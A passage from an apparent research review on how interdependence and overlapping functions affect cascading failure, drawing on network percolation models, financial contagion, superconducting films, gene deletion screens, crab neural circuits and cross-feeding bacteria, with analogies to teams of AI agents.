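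Whitacre and Bender deleted genes, each of which disables one protein, and counted a system as surviving if its performance stayed within 5% of the original. The degenerate systems initially survived 38% of single deletions and the redundant ones 30%. Exploring step by step, they found about 660 sets of deletions that the degenerate systems survived, compared with 280 for the redundant ones. The degenerate systems' advantage grew with the size of the disturbance and of the system.

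To test whether chains caused the advantage, Whitacre and Bender let only proteins that shared a function with a deleted protein change what they did. The redundant systems stayed as robust as before. The degenerate systems lost about half of their robustness and became indistinguishable from the redundant ones, so direct substitution alone gave them no advantage.

Whitacre and Bender conclude that robustness and efficiency do not trade off as simply as discussions of highly optimized tolerance (HOT) propose. Their test counts how many disturbances a system survives but does not measure how much it loses when it fails, so it does not settle the matter. A system could survive more disturbances and still have a heavy tail of losses.

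A later simulation comes closer to measuring losses. *Evolutionary Mechanics* (Whitacre, Rohlfshagen and colleagues, 2011) used an evolutionary algorithm to design fleets of military vehicles, each able to do two kinds of task, for ten expected patterns of demand, and then tested the fleets on new patterns. When demand shifted only between the pairs of tasks that the redundant fleets were built around, those fleets often performed perfectly but occasionally did very badly. The overlapping fleets often fell short, but by less. When demand could shift between any two tasks, the redundant fleets deteriorated much more than the overlapping ones.

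In this simulation, fleets of vehicles with overlapping abilities fell short more often than specialized fleets, but by less. The overlapping fleets took longer to settle which vehicle should do what, although the first few changes brought most of the benefit. When vehicles could not change tasks, both kinds of fleet did equally badly. Whitacre and colleagues left out the cost of designing more types of vehicle and the savings from buying identical ones.

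### When a link means "needs" and when it means "can replace"

These results don't conflict, because the simulations model different kinds of connection between parts. In the lattices, a connection lets fire spread. The immune cells are connected mainly by competition for a limited number of places. In networked buffering, a connection means that one part can replace another. Between specialized AI agents, a connection often means that one depends on the other's output, and none of these simulations includes that kind of dependence.

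Suppose two of the four workers are absent and the other two can divide their time between tasks. There are six possible pairs of absent workers.

| | Paired skills | Ring of skills |
|---|---|---|
| Absent pairs that leave a task with nobody able to do it | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Tasks lost in those cases, if the tasks are separate | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Tasks lost in those cases, if each task needs all the others | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

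If the tasks are separate, the ring's overlap makes losses smaller but more frequent, without changing the average. If the tasks depend on one another, as in a production line, every loss is total and the ring has twice as many of them. The ring still handles shifts in demand better.

An AI agent can depend on another agent and also be able to replace it. For example, an agent that tests code needs another agent to write it, but if the tester can also write code, it can take over when the writer fails. This is easy to arrange when both agents run on the same general model, but it would not help if that model failed. Whitacre and Bender's simulations don't include that risk, because each deletion disables a single protein and leaves its possible replacements working.

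Reassignment also has to happen before the damage spreads. Whitacre and Bender expect networked buffering to work when parts respond quickly compared with the disturbances they face. In their simulations, parts change roles without penalty and do both jobs equally well. A tightly coupled team of AI agents might pass on a faulty result before another agent could take over, and the replacement might be worse at the job.

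## Network models of failure spreading between dependent systems

A power station needs a communications network to control it, and the network's servers need electricity. Physicists, engineers and economists have modelled this kind of dependence, which the simulations of forests, immune cells and overlapping workers left out.

### How two networks bring each other down

Most of this work builds on a model from *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009). The model has two networks with the same number of nodes, which could be power stations in network A and servers in network B. Nodes within each network are linked at random. Each node in A is also paired with a random node in B, and the two depend on each other. A node works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the largest connected group in its own network.

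A failure then unfolds in steps:

1. A random share of the nodes in A fails.
2. Any node in A that has lost its connection to A's main cluster also fails.
3. The partners of all these nodes in B fail.
4. Any node in B that has lost its connection to B's main cluster fails, and so does its partner in A.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until no more nodes fail.

The cascade continues because the two networks have different links. A well-connected node in A may have a partner at the edge of B, so damage that is harmless in one network can cut off nodes in the other. If the links were identical, the same nodes would drop out of both networks and the cascade would stop after one round.

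Let *p* be the share of nodes that survive the first blow, *k* the average number of links per node within its own network, and *P* the share of nodes still working at the end. For a large random network on its own,

*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))

The part in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one link to the surviving main cluster. In a coupled pair, the node's partner needs such a link too, so the bracket appears twice:

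*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))²

The square makes the collapse sudden. When *P* is small, the bracket is roughly *kP*. In a single network, the main cluster therefore shrinks smoothly to nothing as *p* falls to 1/*k*. In the coupled pair, the right-hand side is roughly *pk*²*P*², which is far smaller than *P*, so a small main cluster cannot persist and the pair has either a large one or none. Buldyrev and colleagues found that the main cluster disappears when *p* falls below 2.4554/*k*. Just before that point, it still contains 1.2564/*k* of the nodes.

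With four links per node, a single network fragments only after losing 75% of its nodes, while the coupled pair collapses after losing about 39%. Solving the two equations gives the outcome for other amounts of damage.

| Nodes removed at the start | Still working in a single network | Still working in a coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
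| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

Coupling makes the two systems perform slightly worse after small failures and much worse after large ones. It adds fragility without adding robustness because the model gives dependence no benefits. Any evidence that specialization makes everyday failures rarer has to come from other sources.

The collapse can also slow down before it speeds up again. When 40% of the nodes fail at the start, the share still working after each of the first five stages of the cascade is 53%, 43%, 39%, 36% and 34%. Each of the next five stages removes less than two percentage points. Then the losses grow again, and by the fifteenth stage no nodes work. Zhou, Bashan and colleagues (2012), in *Simultaneous first and second order percolation transitions in interdependent networks*, explain that during such a plateau each failure causes about one more on average. Very close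 to the threshold, whether the cascade dies out or destroys the system depends on chance.

Independent faults would almost never start such a collapse in a large system. If each of 1,000 nodes fails on 1% of days, about ten fail on an average day, and the pair could survive losing more than 380. In this model, the most likely trigger for a total cascade is therefore a common-mode failure, which disables many nodes at once. The threshold is less exact in small networks and is a poor guide to how a team of five agents would behave.

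Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, nodes with very many links, lose their protective effect when two networks depend on each other. A single network with a few hubs and many poorly connected nodes is very hard to break up through random failures. In a coupled pair, a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner and fail with it. Coupled networks with hubs are therefore more vulnerable than coupled networks in which every node has a similar number of links.

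### Partial and one-way dependence

Few real systems depend on each other completely, since some servers, for example, have emergency generators. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, therefore let only a fraction of the nodes in each network depend on the other. Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010) review this work and show results for pairs of networks with 50,000 nodes in total. The main cluster vanished suddenly when 80% of nodes depended on the other network, but shrank gradually, much as in a single network, when only 10% did.

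Collapse can switch from gradual to sudden at quite a low level of dependence. If every node in B depends on A, the switch comes once about 21% of the nodes in A depend on B. If no node in A depends on B, damage can't spread back to A and the decline is gradual. In the equations that Parshani and colleagues use, with four links per node, B fragments after A loses about 60% of its nodes when only B depends on A, compared with 39% when dependence runs both ways.

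A coding agent and a testing agent that wait for each other form such a loop, but a chain of AI agents that only passes work forward does not. If the chain needs every stage, one failure can still stop all of it, as in the example of the ten specialists.

Weak dependence offers less protection when nodes can connect only to their neighbours, as on a map. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) reports that a square grid collapses suddenly with any nonzero share of dependent nodes. *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Lattice Networks* (Li, Bashan and colleagues, 2012) found a gradual decline when nodes that depended on each other were less than about eight grid steps apart. The system was most vulnerable at about eight steps, collapsing after it lost 26% of its nodes. It could lose 32% when the distance was unlimited, and 41% when the paired nodes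 were in the same place.

When nodes depend on others an intermediate distance away, a local hole of failed nodes can grow until the whole system fails. *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* (Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin, 2023) describes conditions in which any hole above a certain size grows this way. That size doesn't depend on how large the system is, so a bigger system of this kind is no safer from a local failure.

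Links between networks can also provide alternatives. *Percolation in Interdependent and Interconnected Networks* (Hu, Ksherim and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of European airports and railways, which bring each other passengers, but travellers can also take a train when an airport closes. In the paper's model, alternative links make the system more robust, while dependency links make it less robust. When every node depends on a partner, adding an average of one alternative link per node has the same effect as raising *k* by one. With *k* = 4, this raises the damage needed for collapse from 39% to 51%, though the collapse is still sudden.

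### A laboratory test

Gross and colleagues point out that researchers cannot break power grids to test this theory. In *Interdependent Superconducting Networks*, Bonamassa, Gross and colleagues (2022) tested it with superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. They used two thin films of indium oxide, each of which behaved like a grid of tiny junctions that stop superconducting at slightly different temperatures. A layer between the films blocked electric current but let heat through.

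When Bonamassa and colleagues warmed each film separately, it gradually lost its superconductivity and regained it along the same path when cooled. The two films made this transition at different temperatures. When large enough currents ran through both films at once, the films switched abruptly at the same temperature. A junction that stopped superconducting heated up and warmed the junction opposite it in the other film. If that junction also failed, the current in its film shifted to other junctions, which could then fail and heat the first film.

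The film that failed at the lower temperature largely determined when both failed, so the stronger film lost much of its advantage. To recover, the films had to cool below the temperature at which they had failed, because the remaining hot spots kept neighbouring junctions from recovering.

The experiment shows that two-way dependence can turn gradual failures into sudden ones in a physical system, and that the dependence may not appear until the system is under load. The abrupt switch occurred only at currents of about 15 microamperes or more, so a test at low current would have missed it. Tests of AI components under light use could miss a similar effect, for example if agents compete for the same computing capacity only when demand is high.

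The effect of long-range coupling can depend on how the dependence works. Yadid, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks*, later modeled the same system but accounted for heat weakening as it spreads. In their model, long-range coupling could help the films stay superconducting as they warmed, whereas in the abstract models it is destabilizing.

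### When connections also help

Engineers usually connect systems because the connection does something useful. Models that include a benefit often reach different conclusions.

Links between networks can give excess load somewhere to go. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) applied the sandpile model, in which grains stand for load, to two networks of 2,000 nodes and varied the number of links between them. As the share of nodes linked to the other network rose from 0.1% to about 7.5%, the chance that more than half of one network toppled fell by 70%, because the second network absorbed load that would otherwise have stayed in the first. With more links than that, large cascades became more common again, because load could return more easily and the extra links let the system hold more of it.

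For one network, a moderate number of links made large cascades rarer and small ones more common, the reverse of the tradeoff that specialization may bring. For the two networks together, every added link made the largest cascades somewhat larger. Brummitt and colleagues attributed most of this growth to the added load. When they redirected existing links instead of adding new ones, the largest system-wide cascades barely grew. But in an earlier paper, *Sandpile cascades on interacting tree-like networks* (2010), they found that connected networks more often had cascades that were large in both networks. An owner who looks only at their own network may therefore add links that increase the risk to the whole system.

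Another benefit is control. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, simulated a Polish power grid with 2,383 nodes. Electricity in the simulation followed the laws of physics, so a failed line could overload another one far away. A communications network let a control centre see overloads and cut supply or demand in selected places to stop a cascade. Korkali and colleagues disabled 5% of the nodes at random and measured how often the grid still served at least half of its demand. They varied the share of power nodes with a communications link and tried three assumptions about failures:

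- In the "Ideal" version, communications never failed. More coupling made the grid more robust.
- In the "Intermediate" version, a communications node could fail if its area lost power, with a probability equal to the share of local demand lost. More coupling still made the grid more robust, though less so.
- In the "Vulnerable" version, the failure of a communications node also shut down the power equipment it was linked to. More coupling made the grid less robust, as in the model by Buldyrev and colleagues.

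Korkali and colleagues consider the third version unrealistic, because real control systems have batteries, and power equipment keeps running without instructions. Havlin and colleagues attribute Italy's 2003 blackout, the usual example, to the coupling of power and communications. Korkali and colleagues say that communications failures slowed the recovery but did not widen the blackout. Their own measure does not distinguish a grid that serves 40% of its demand from one that serves none, so it could miss a case where more coupling makes bad outcomes rarer but the worst ones worse.

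In finance, the benefit of interdependence is that banks share losses. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, modelled banks that lend to one another and also owe money to outsiders, such as depositors, whom they must pay first. So if a bank cannot pay its debts, the banks that lent to it take the first losses and may fail too.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the size of the shock matters. Ten banks can each absorb a loss of 10 before failing. One collapses, leaving the others with a total loss of either 36 or 180. In a ring, each bank owes money to only one other, so the loss passes from bank to bank and shrinks by 10 each time. If all the banks lend to one another, the nine survivors split the loss equally. If the banks form two separate groups of five, only the four others in the failed bank's group share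 the loss.

| Loss passed on | Further failures in a ring | Further failures if all are linked | Further failures with two separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 180 | 9 | 9 | 4 |

Linking all the banks protects them from the small loss, because each absorbs only 4. When the loss is large, each absorbs 20 and they all fail. Splitting the banks into separate groups limits the damage to one group, and depositors bear more of the loss. Acemoglu and colleagues proved more generally that full linkage is the most stable arrangement for small shocks and the ring is the least stable, but that weakly connected groups are safer than full linkage when shocks are large enough.

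Of these models, this one is closest to the robust-yet-fragile tradeoff, because the same connections that contain small failures also spread large ones. Economists also call such networks "robust-yet-fragile", but they use the term slightly differently from Carlson and Doyle. In finance, according to *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020), the term compares how a network copes with different types of shock, whether or not a designer expected them.

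*Mapping systemic risk* (2014) reports that the number of failures caused by a single shock also follows a heavy-tailed distribution when a few banks have far more connections than the rest.

### Which assumptions matter for AI

The models give different results mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what happens to a part when the one it relies on fails. In the model by Buldyrev and colleagues, the part stops working. In the more realistic power-grid versions, it keeps running without guidance, and in the banking model, it takes a loss it may be able to absorb.

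An AI system could fit any of these, depending on its design. For example, a coding agent might send its work to a reviewing agent. If the coder has to wait for approval, it stops whenever the reviewer does, and adding more required reviewers makes stoppages more likely. If it can continue without approval, it keeps working when the reviewer fails, but mistakes the reviewer would have caught get through. The power-grid model captures only part of the designer's choice between stoppages and missed mistakes, because grid equipment is reasonably safe to run without instructions.

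Spare capacity plays the same role as the banks' ability to absorb losses. If one of ten agents fails and the other nine can each take on a ninth of its work, the team keeps going. If five fail, each remaining agent has to do twice its normal work. A team with enough spare capacity for the first case but not the second would handle single failures well but could fail completely if several agents failed at once.

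The results also depend on whether losses are measured in one network or across the whole system. Brummitt and colleagues found that links could protect one network while making the worst cascades across the system larger. Similarly, a company may reduce its own outages by adding an outside AI service as a backup, but many companies with the same backup could overload it if they all need it at once.

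### Models of AI agent populations

Researchers have begun to apply network models to AI agents, mostly to study how agents influence one another. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated up to 100,000 agents that repeatedly met in pairs and tried to choose the same word. The agents' choices followed response probabilities taken from four older language models. Once a population of 10,000 had settled on one word, the researchers replaced some agents with ones that always used the other word. They looked for the smallest share of these replacements that changed the whole population's choice in at least half of the runs.

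In the network with the most pronounced hubs, the median share of stubborn agents needed to tip the population was 16% when they were placed at random, 35% when they had few connections and 3% when they were the hubs. For most of the models, these populations were also easier to tip than ones in which any agent could meet any other, so a test that lets all agents interact freely may make a system look safer than it is.

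Agents may also amplify one another's early choices. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), large populations of agents recommended unfamiliar songs, either with or without seeing how many recommendations each song already had. Agents that saw the counts produced extreme and unpredictable favourites, whose popularity depended less and less on the songs' own appeal. These agents were generally far more prone to herding than people in a similar experiment, and their cascades were less likely to self-correct.

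In both studies, the agents keep working while a choice spreads among them. This is also a form of interdependence, though it differs from a server losing power. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how errors could spread similarly within a team, where an agent typically accepts a flawed result and builds on it, and the next agent does the same. Buldyrev and colleagues' model leaves out this kind of failure because its broken nodes stop working. A wrong answer can be harder to contain than a missing one because the next agent may have no sign that anything has failed.

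## Laboratory experiments on genes, neurons and dependent bacteria

The network models relied on assumptions about what happens to one part when another fails, but biologists can observe it directly. They disable a gene, heat a nerve circuit or give an antibiotic to a community of bacteria, and then measure what still works.

### Degeneracy and how to measure it

In *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (2001), Edelman and Gally argued that degeneracy, in which structurally different parts can do the same job, occurs at every level of biology and helps organisms survive damage. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* (Tieri, Grignolio and colleagues, 2010) repeats some of their examples, including different stretches of DNA that can encode the same protein and parallel pathways in cells for making and breaking down the same substances.

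Edelman and Gally also noticed that engineers rarely build this way. Whitacre (2010) explains in *Degeneracy: a link between evolvability, robustness and complexity* that planners usually give each component one function, remove overlaps so they can trace cause and effect, and add identical spares for protection. Nobody assigns functions in a cell, and one part may contribute to several. Whitacre acknowledged that degeneracy's total contribution to biological robustness was unknown.

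Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999) quantified the idea in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks* using *mutual information* (MI), the number of bits that the state of one thing reveals about the state of another. MI alone does not show which of the two influences the other, so they injected random noise into a chosen group of parts. If nothing else in the system varies, any MI between those parts and the output must come from the parts' effect on the output.

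The calculation covers groups of every size *k*, up to all *n* parts of the system. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, give it in this form:

degeneracy = sum over *k* of [average MI between a group of *k* parts and the output − (*k*/*n*) × MI between the whole system and the output]

The second term is what a group of *k* parts would contribute if every part had its own separate share of influence. Degeneracy is therefore positive when groups of parts influence the output by more than their share, on average, because their influence overlaps. The matching formula for redundancy, which Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011), in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy*, restate, uses only single parts and the whole:

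redundancy = sum of the MI between each single part and the output − MI between the whole system and the output

Suppose a system has four parts and yes-or-no outputs. A disturbed part passes one bit of information to each output it can change.

| Arrangement | Average bits from 1, 2, 3 and 4 parts | Redundancy | Degeneracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each part controls its own output | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 0 |
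| All four parts control one output | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Each part controls two of four outputs, and each output has two parts | 2, 3.3, 4, 4 | 4 | 3.3 |

The last row applies equally to the ring of four workers in the earlier example and to the two pairs with identical skills. Each task has two workers in both arrangements, so their degeneracy scores are the same, even though the ring copes better with shifts in demand. The score reflects overlapping influence but not the chains of reassignment that give the ring its advantage.

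The measure also has practical limits. Kocaoglu and Alexander applied it to simulated networks of ten genes and found that the score rose as they cut more connections. Isolated genes had stopped changing, and the measure treats a steady output the same whether the system is robust or the part is cut off. The score behaved as expected only after they gave every gene some random activity. Calculating the score for larger networks is infeasible, since 100 parts that can each be on or off have about 10^30 possible states.

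Albert and colleagues propose a simpler measure, the share of links a network could lose without changing which parts can influence which others, or whether that influence is positive or negative. Their software can estimate it for networks of several thousand parts. But the measure uses only a map of the connections, so it cannot show whether the remaining routes would work as well as the lost links.

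### Deleting genes one at a time

Removing a part is a more direct way to find out whether it is spare. More than two decades ago, a consortium of laboratories deleted the genes of baker's yeast one by one. According to *Phenomics approaches to understand genetic networks and gene function in yeast*, yeast could survive the loss of any one of about 5,000 genes, while about 1,000 were essential. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* has even fewer essential genes. *The Genome-Wide Interaction Network of Nutrient Stress Genes in Escherichia coli* reports 303 essential genes out of about 4,300, or 7%, under the best growing conditions.

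Most of the other genes matter under some conditions. Hillenmeyer, Fung and colleagues (2008) note in *The Chemical Genomic Portrait of Yeast* that deleting any one of about 80% of yeast genes has no obvious effect in a rich growth medium. They ran 1,144 tests that exposed collections of deletion strains to drugs and other stresses, and 97% of the deletions had a measurable effect on growth in at least one condition.

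Many genes that seem dispensable are therefore useful under unusual conditions. An engineer who tested yeast only in rich medium would see no harm from most single-gene deletions. Similarly, a company that tests a pruned AI system only on routine requests could miss the harm done by pruning. The 97% figure counts any measurable effect, which may only be slower growth, so these genes are not necessarily all essential in some condition. Yeast in the wild may also never encounter some of the laboratory's drugs, so the figure does not show that each gene evolved as protection against a rare danger.

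*Comparative analysis of gene importance in Escherichia coli across growth conditions* reports that the role of about 35% of *E. coli* genes is still unclear, and that a single error in choosing which genes to leave out of a minimal genome can make the organism unviable. *Recent advances in the characterization of essential genes* concludes that whether a gene is essential depends on the environment and on which other genes are present.

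### Deleting two genes at once

Deleting genes in pairs shows the importance of other genes more clearly. *E. coli* has parallel systems for carrying proteins to its outer membrane. The cell survives if it loses either one, but dies if it loses both. Geneticists call this *synthetic lethality*.

*A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* (Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues, 2016) searched for such effects in more than 23 million yeast strains, each with mutations in two genes. The researchers compared each strain's growth with the growth expected if the two mutations acted independently. For example, if one mutation reduces growth to 90% of normal and another to 80%, a strain with both should grow at 72%. For about 550,000 pairs of mutations, the strain grew less than expected or died, and for about 350,000 it grew more.

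The average gene had harmful combinations with about 100 others, or 2% of those tested. Most pairs of mutations therefore do no extra damage, but a cell has far too many pairs for anyone to find the dangerous ones by watching ordinary failures. The tenth of genes with the most harmful combinations had about 340 each. Essential genes, which Costanzo and colleagues had to weaken rather than delete, had about five times as many as nonessential ones.

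The results also help distinguish parts that need each other from parts that can replace each other. When two nonessential genes contribute to the same group of proteins, losing both often does no more harm than losing one, because the first loss has already disabled the group. When two genes belong to alternative routes, the second loss does much more harm than the first. Researchers can test other systems the same way, by removing parts one at a time and then together. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (2020) uses this reasoning to explain why two brain injuries can cause a greater deficit than the sum of their separate effects.

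A stressful environment can take the place of the second mutation. *Chemical-genetic profile analysis of five inhibitory compounds in yeast* describes how a cell that has lost one pathway may grow normally until a drug blocks the pathway compensating for it. This is one way a gene can look useless in rich medium but still matter in one of Hillenmeyer and colleagues' tests.

A system can also lose spare capacity without visibly failing. *Mutations that confer resistance to sodium azide*, a 2026 study, found 336 essential genes in a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, 397 in a strain without the gene *tig*, and 451 in a strain that also lacked *dsbC*. The cell survives both deletions, but together they appear to leave it with a third more genes whose loss would kill it.

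The exact increase is uncertain. The researchers identified essential genes by inserting pieces of DNA throughout the genome and looking for genes with no insertions among the surviving cells. They had 574,250 insertions for the original strain but only 341,181 for the strain with two deletions. With fewer insertions, a nonessential gene is more likely to be missed by chance and look essential. Counts also vary with the method. Goodall, Robinson and colleagues (2018), in *The Essential Genome of Escherichia coli K-12*, found both new essential genes and errors in earlier lists.

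Many parts with overlapping functions offer little protection if they all rely on the same few other parts. Tieri and colleagues describe such an arrangement, which they call a *bow tie*, in the immune system. About ten types of receptor with overlapping abilities to detect microbes can activate more than 500 genes, but their signals pass through only four adaptor molecules. Mice that lack such hub proteins are severely impaired in detecting microbes, a defect that Tieri and colleagues call fatal. The dispatcher in a routed collection of AI models is in a similar position, no matter how many models it can choose from.

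### Crab circuits that differ only under stress

Degeneracy also occurs between individuals. A small group of neurons in the crab *Cancer borealis* produces the *pyloric rhythm*, a repeating pattern that moves part of the stomach. Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated millions of versions of this circuit and found that ones with very different connection strengths and electrical properties could produce nearly the same rhythm (*Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, 2004). According to *Brain’s Best Kept Secret*, recordings from crabs confirmed that animals with different circuits have the same rhythmic activity.

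Marder's laboratory then looked for conditions that would expose the differences. In *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes* (2012), Tang, Taylor and colleagues warmed circuits removed from crabs. Earlier work had shown that between 7°C and 23°C, the neurons fired in nearly the same relative order and timing in every animal. Above 23°C, the timing varied more from animal to animal, and at more extreme temperatures the circuits "crashed", losing their rhythm until they cooled. Circuits from crabs kept in cold water became less regular in the heat than those from crabs kept in warm water.

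Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018) tested the effects of pH in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly and differentially to extreme extracellular pH*. The pyloric rhythm and the rhythm that drives the heart generally kept going between pH 6.1 and pH 8.8, a wider range than the researchers expected. Outside that range, the pyloric rhythm was more sensitive to acid and the heart rhythm to alkali. Circuits from different animals broke down in different ways.

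A circuit's normal behaviour is thus a poor guide to where it will fail. But the variation among circuits protects the population. If all crabs had the same circuit, a temperature just above its limit would stop every stomach at once, much as a single spark killed nearly all the hares in the lattice simulation. Because the circuits vary, they fail at different temperatures. This evidence concerns diversity among self-contained units, since no crab depends on another crab's rhythm.

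### Bacteria that must feed one another

The closest biological test of dependence comes from Adamowicz, Flynn and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-feeding modulates antibiotic tolerance in bacterial communities*. They used an engineered community of three species, each of which needed something from the others:

- *E. coli* digested lactose and released acetate, the source of carbon for the other two. It could not make methionine, an amino acid it needed.
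- *Salmonella enterica* released methionine.
- *Methylobacterium extorquens* broke down a compound called methylamine and released nitrogen in a form that the others could use.

Adamowicz and colleagues could remove this dependence by adding all the necessary nutrients to the growth medium. The same strains could then grow alone or compete with one another. The comparison is cleaner because the "self-sufficient" bacteria had the same genes as the dependent ones and differed only in their need for one another.

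They put about 10,000 cells of each species into small wells with different doses of an antibiotic. For each arrangement, they recorded the lowest dose that prevented visible growth for three times as long as the bacteria took to grow without the drug. They repeated each test at least eight times, with these median results in micrograms per millilitre:

| Arrangement | Ampicillin | Tetracycline |
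|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* alone | 2 | 2 |
| *Salmonella* alone | 1 | 50 |
| *Methylobacterium* alone | 100 | 5 |
| All three, feeding one another | 1 | 4 |
| All three, competing | No clear difference from 100 | No clear difference from 50 |

When the species depended on one another, the community stopped growing at about the dose that stopped its weakest member. Judging by the medians, the community tolerated a hundredth of the ampicillin that *Methylobacterium* tolerated alone. Adamowicz and colleagues describe the drop as fifty-fold, and the exact ratio is uncertain because the highest doses tested were far apart. When the same three species competed instead, the community was as tolerant as its strongest member, which shows that dependence caused the drop.

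At a dose of 10 micrograms, for example, either drug would stop two of the three species if each species grew alone. The remaining species still grows in the competing community, but nothing grows in the cross-feeding community. Cross-feeding turns partial damage into total damage, as replacing ten generalists with ten required specialists did in the earlier example.

Diversity also had opposite effects in the two communities. Different species were most sensitive to ampicillin and to tetracycline, and the competing community survived moderate doses of both because one member could always grow. In the cross-feeding community, any member's sensitivity to a drug made the whole community sensitive to it. By the same reasoning, using AI models from different developers helps if one model can take over from another, but if every model must work, each adds its own way for the system to fail.

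Over a longer period, competition could eliminate the most tolerant species before the drug arrived, a risk that this experiment largely concealed. *Methylobacterium* grew so poorly alongside the others that it did not appear in competing cultures without antibiotic. It took over under ampicillin only because the researchers had added it at the start and the drug then held back its competitors. Cross-feeding keeps all the species present because each depends on the others.

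### Exceptions and later experiments

A community's drug tolerance did not always exactly match that of its weakest member grown alone. *E. coli* tolerated twice as much tetracycline in the cross-feeding community as alone. Waiting for nutrients from its partners delayed its growth, which probably protected it because tetracycline breaks down quickly. When Adamowicz and colleagues left the medium containing the drug to stand for 20 hours before adding the bacteria, *E. coli* growing alone also tolerated more tetracycline.

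On solid agar, *Methylobacterium* could protect the other members more directly. It makes an enzyme that destroys ampicillin, and *E. coli* and *Salmonella* grew closer to a disc of the drug when *Methylobacterium* was nearby. But *Methylobacterium* itself still did worse in the cross-feeding community, where the bare zone around the disc was 37 millimetres wide for it, compared with 27 when it grew alone. With tetracycline, which *Methylobacterium* did not neutralize, the zone for *Salmonella* widened from 9 millimetres alone to 41 in the community.

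Partial dependence on other bacteria did less damage. Adamowicz and colleagues also tested *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that infects the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis. It grows poorly on mucus by itself and much better when other bacteria break the mucus down. Ampicillin had no visible effect on *Pseudomonas* growing alone at doses up to 25 micrograms. When it grew with its partners, doses of 5 micrograms or more reduced its growth because the drug harmed the partners. Its growth fell by about half, whereas growth in the engineered community stopped completely.

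Adamowicz and Harcombe (2020), in *Weakest-Link Dynamics Predict Apparent Antibiotic Interactions in a Model Cross-Feeding Community*, extended the principle to combinations of drugs. If one drug mainly stops *E. coli* and another mainly stops *Salmonella*, a community that needs both species should stop growing as soon as either drug reaches its own effective dose. *Cross-feeding modulates the rate and mechanism of antibiotic resistance evolution* reports that resistance evolved more slowly when *E. coli* and *Salmonella* depended on each other than when each grew alone. A mutation that helps one species is of little use while its partner remains vulnerable, so dependence can slow adaptation to a new threat as well as lower the dose that causes a collapse.

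The review *Microbial interactions in facilitating antibiotic activity and resistance evolution* describes natural communities that make their members more sensitive to antibiotics and others that protect them. Sensitivity can also increase for reasons other than dependence. For example, competition for resources can lead resistant bacteria to cluster together, leaving vulnerable species outside the area where the drug has broken down.

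### Why bacteria give up self-sufficiency

Cross-feeding is nearly universal among bacteria despite the dangers of dependence, partly because it can give them a large advantage in ordinary conditions. In *Fitness and stability of obligate cross-feeding interactions* (2014), Pande, Merker and colleagues deleted genes from *E. coli* to create strains that each needed one amino acid and released another. In most pairings, two such strains together grew faster than the self-sufficient original, even in direct competition with it. Each strain saved more resources by not making one amino acid than it used to make extra of the other.

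The antibiotic experiments showed the disadvantage of dependence but no such gain from specialization. Adamowicz and colleagues' bacteria took longer to grow when they had to feed one another. Together, the two sets of experiments support both halves of the tradeoff: faster growth in good conditions and total collapse under a threat that only some members can withstand. However, they used different strains and conditions, and neither measured both halves in one community.

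Dependence can also evolve without reciprocal help. Morris, Lenski and Zinser (2012) explained how in *The Black Queen Hypothesis*, named after the queen of spades, which players of Hearts usually try to avoid. Some useful functions are "leaky", meaning that a cell that performs them also benefits its neighbours. A cell that loses the gene for a leaky function saves resources and still gets most of the benefit from its neighbours. *Prochlorococcus*, a very common ocean bacterium, lacks an enzyme that destroys toxic hydrogen peroxide, but it survives because other microbes remove the peroxide from the water.

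Rare disasters may not prevent this dependence, because it can spread in the time between them. Suppose making a nutrient slows growth by 2% per generation, and one cell in a million loses the ability to make it. If neighbours provide enough of the nutrient, that cell's descendants will be as numerous as the nutrient-makers after about 700 generations, or about a month at one generation an hour. A drug that would kill the makers, and so starve the cells that depend on them, may arrive only once in ten years.

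Morris and colleagues predict that such losses continue until the remaining makers produce just enough for the community, at which point losing the gene is no longer an advantage. Many organisms then depend on a few "helpers" that produce little surplus. Each lineage gains or loses according to its own growth, so the danger to the community as a whole does not affect which genes are lost.

### What carries over to engineered systems

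Unlike a bacterial lineage, a company that owns all the parts of an AI system can choose to keep an expensive, rarely used general model. Separate companies are closer to the Black Queen case. Each may save money by giving up its own system and buying the same outside service as the others, without considering how a failure of that service would harm everyone else.

Bacterial populations also recover quickly. If a drug kills all but one cell in a million, the survivors need only about 20 doublings to restore the population, which can take less than a day. AI models are easy to copy too, so an operator can restart thousands of them after a crash. But the surviving bacteria are often the ones that resisted the drug, whereas a restarted model still has the same flaw. Restarting it also doesn't restore a deleted database or recover money paid to a thief.

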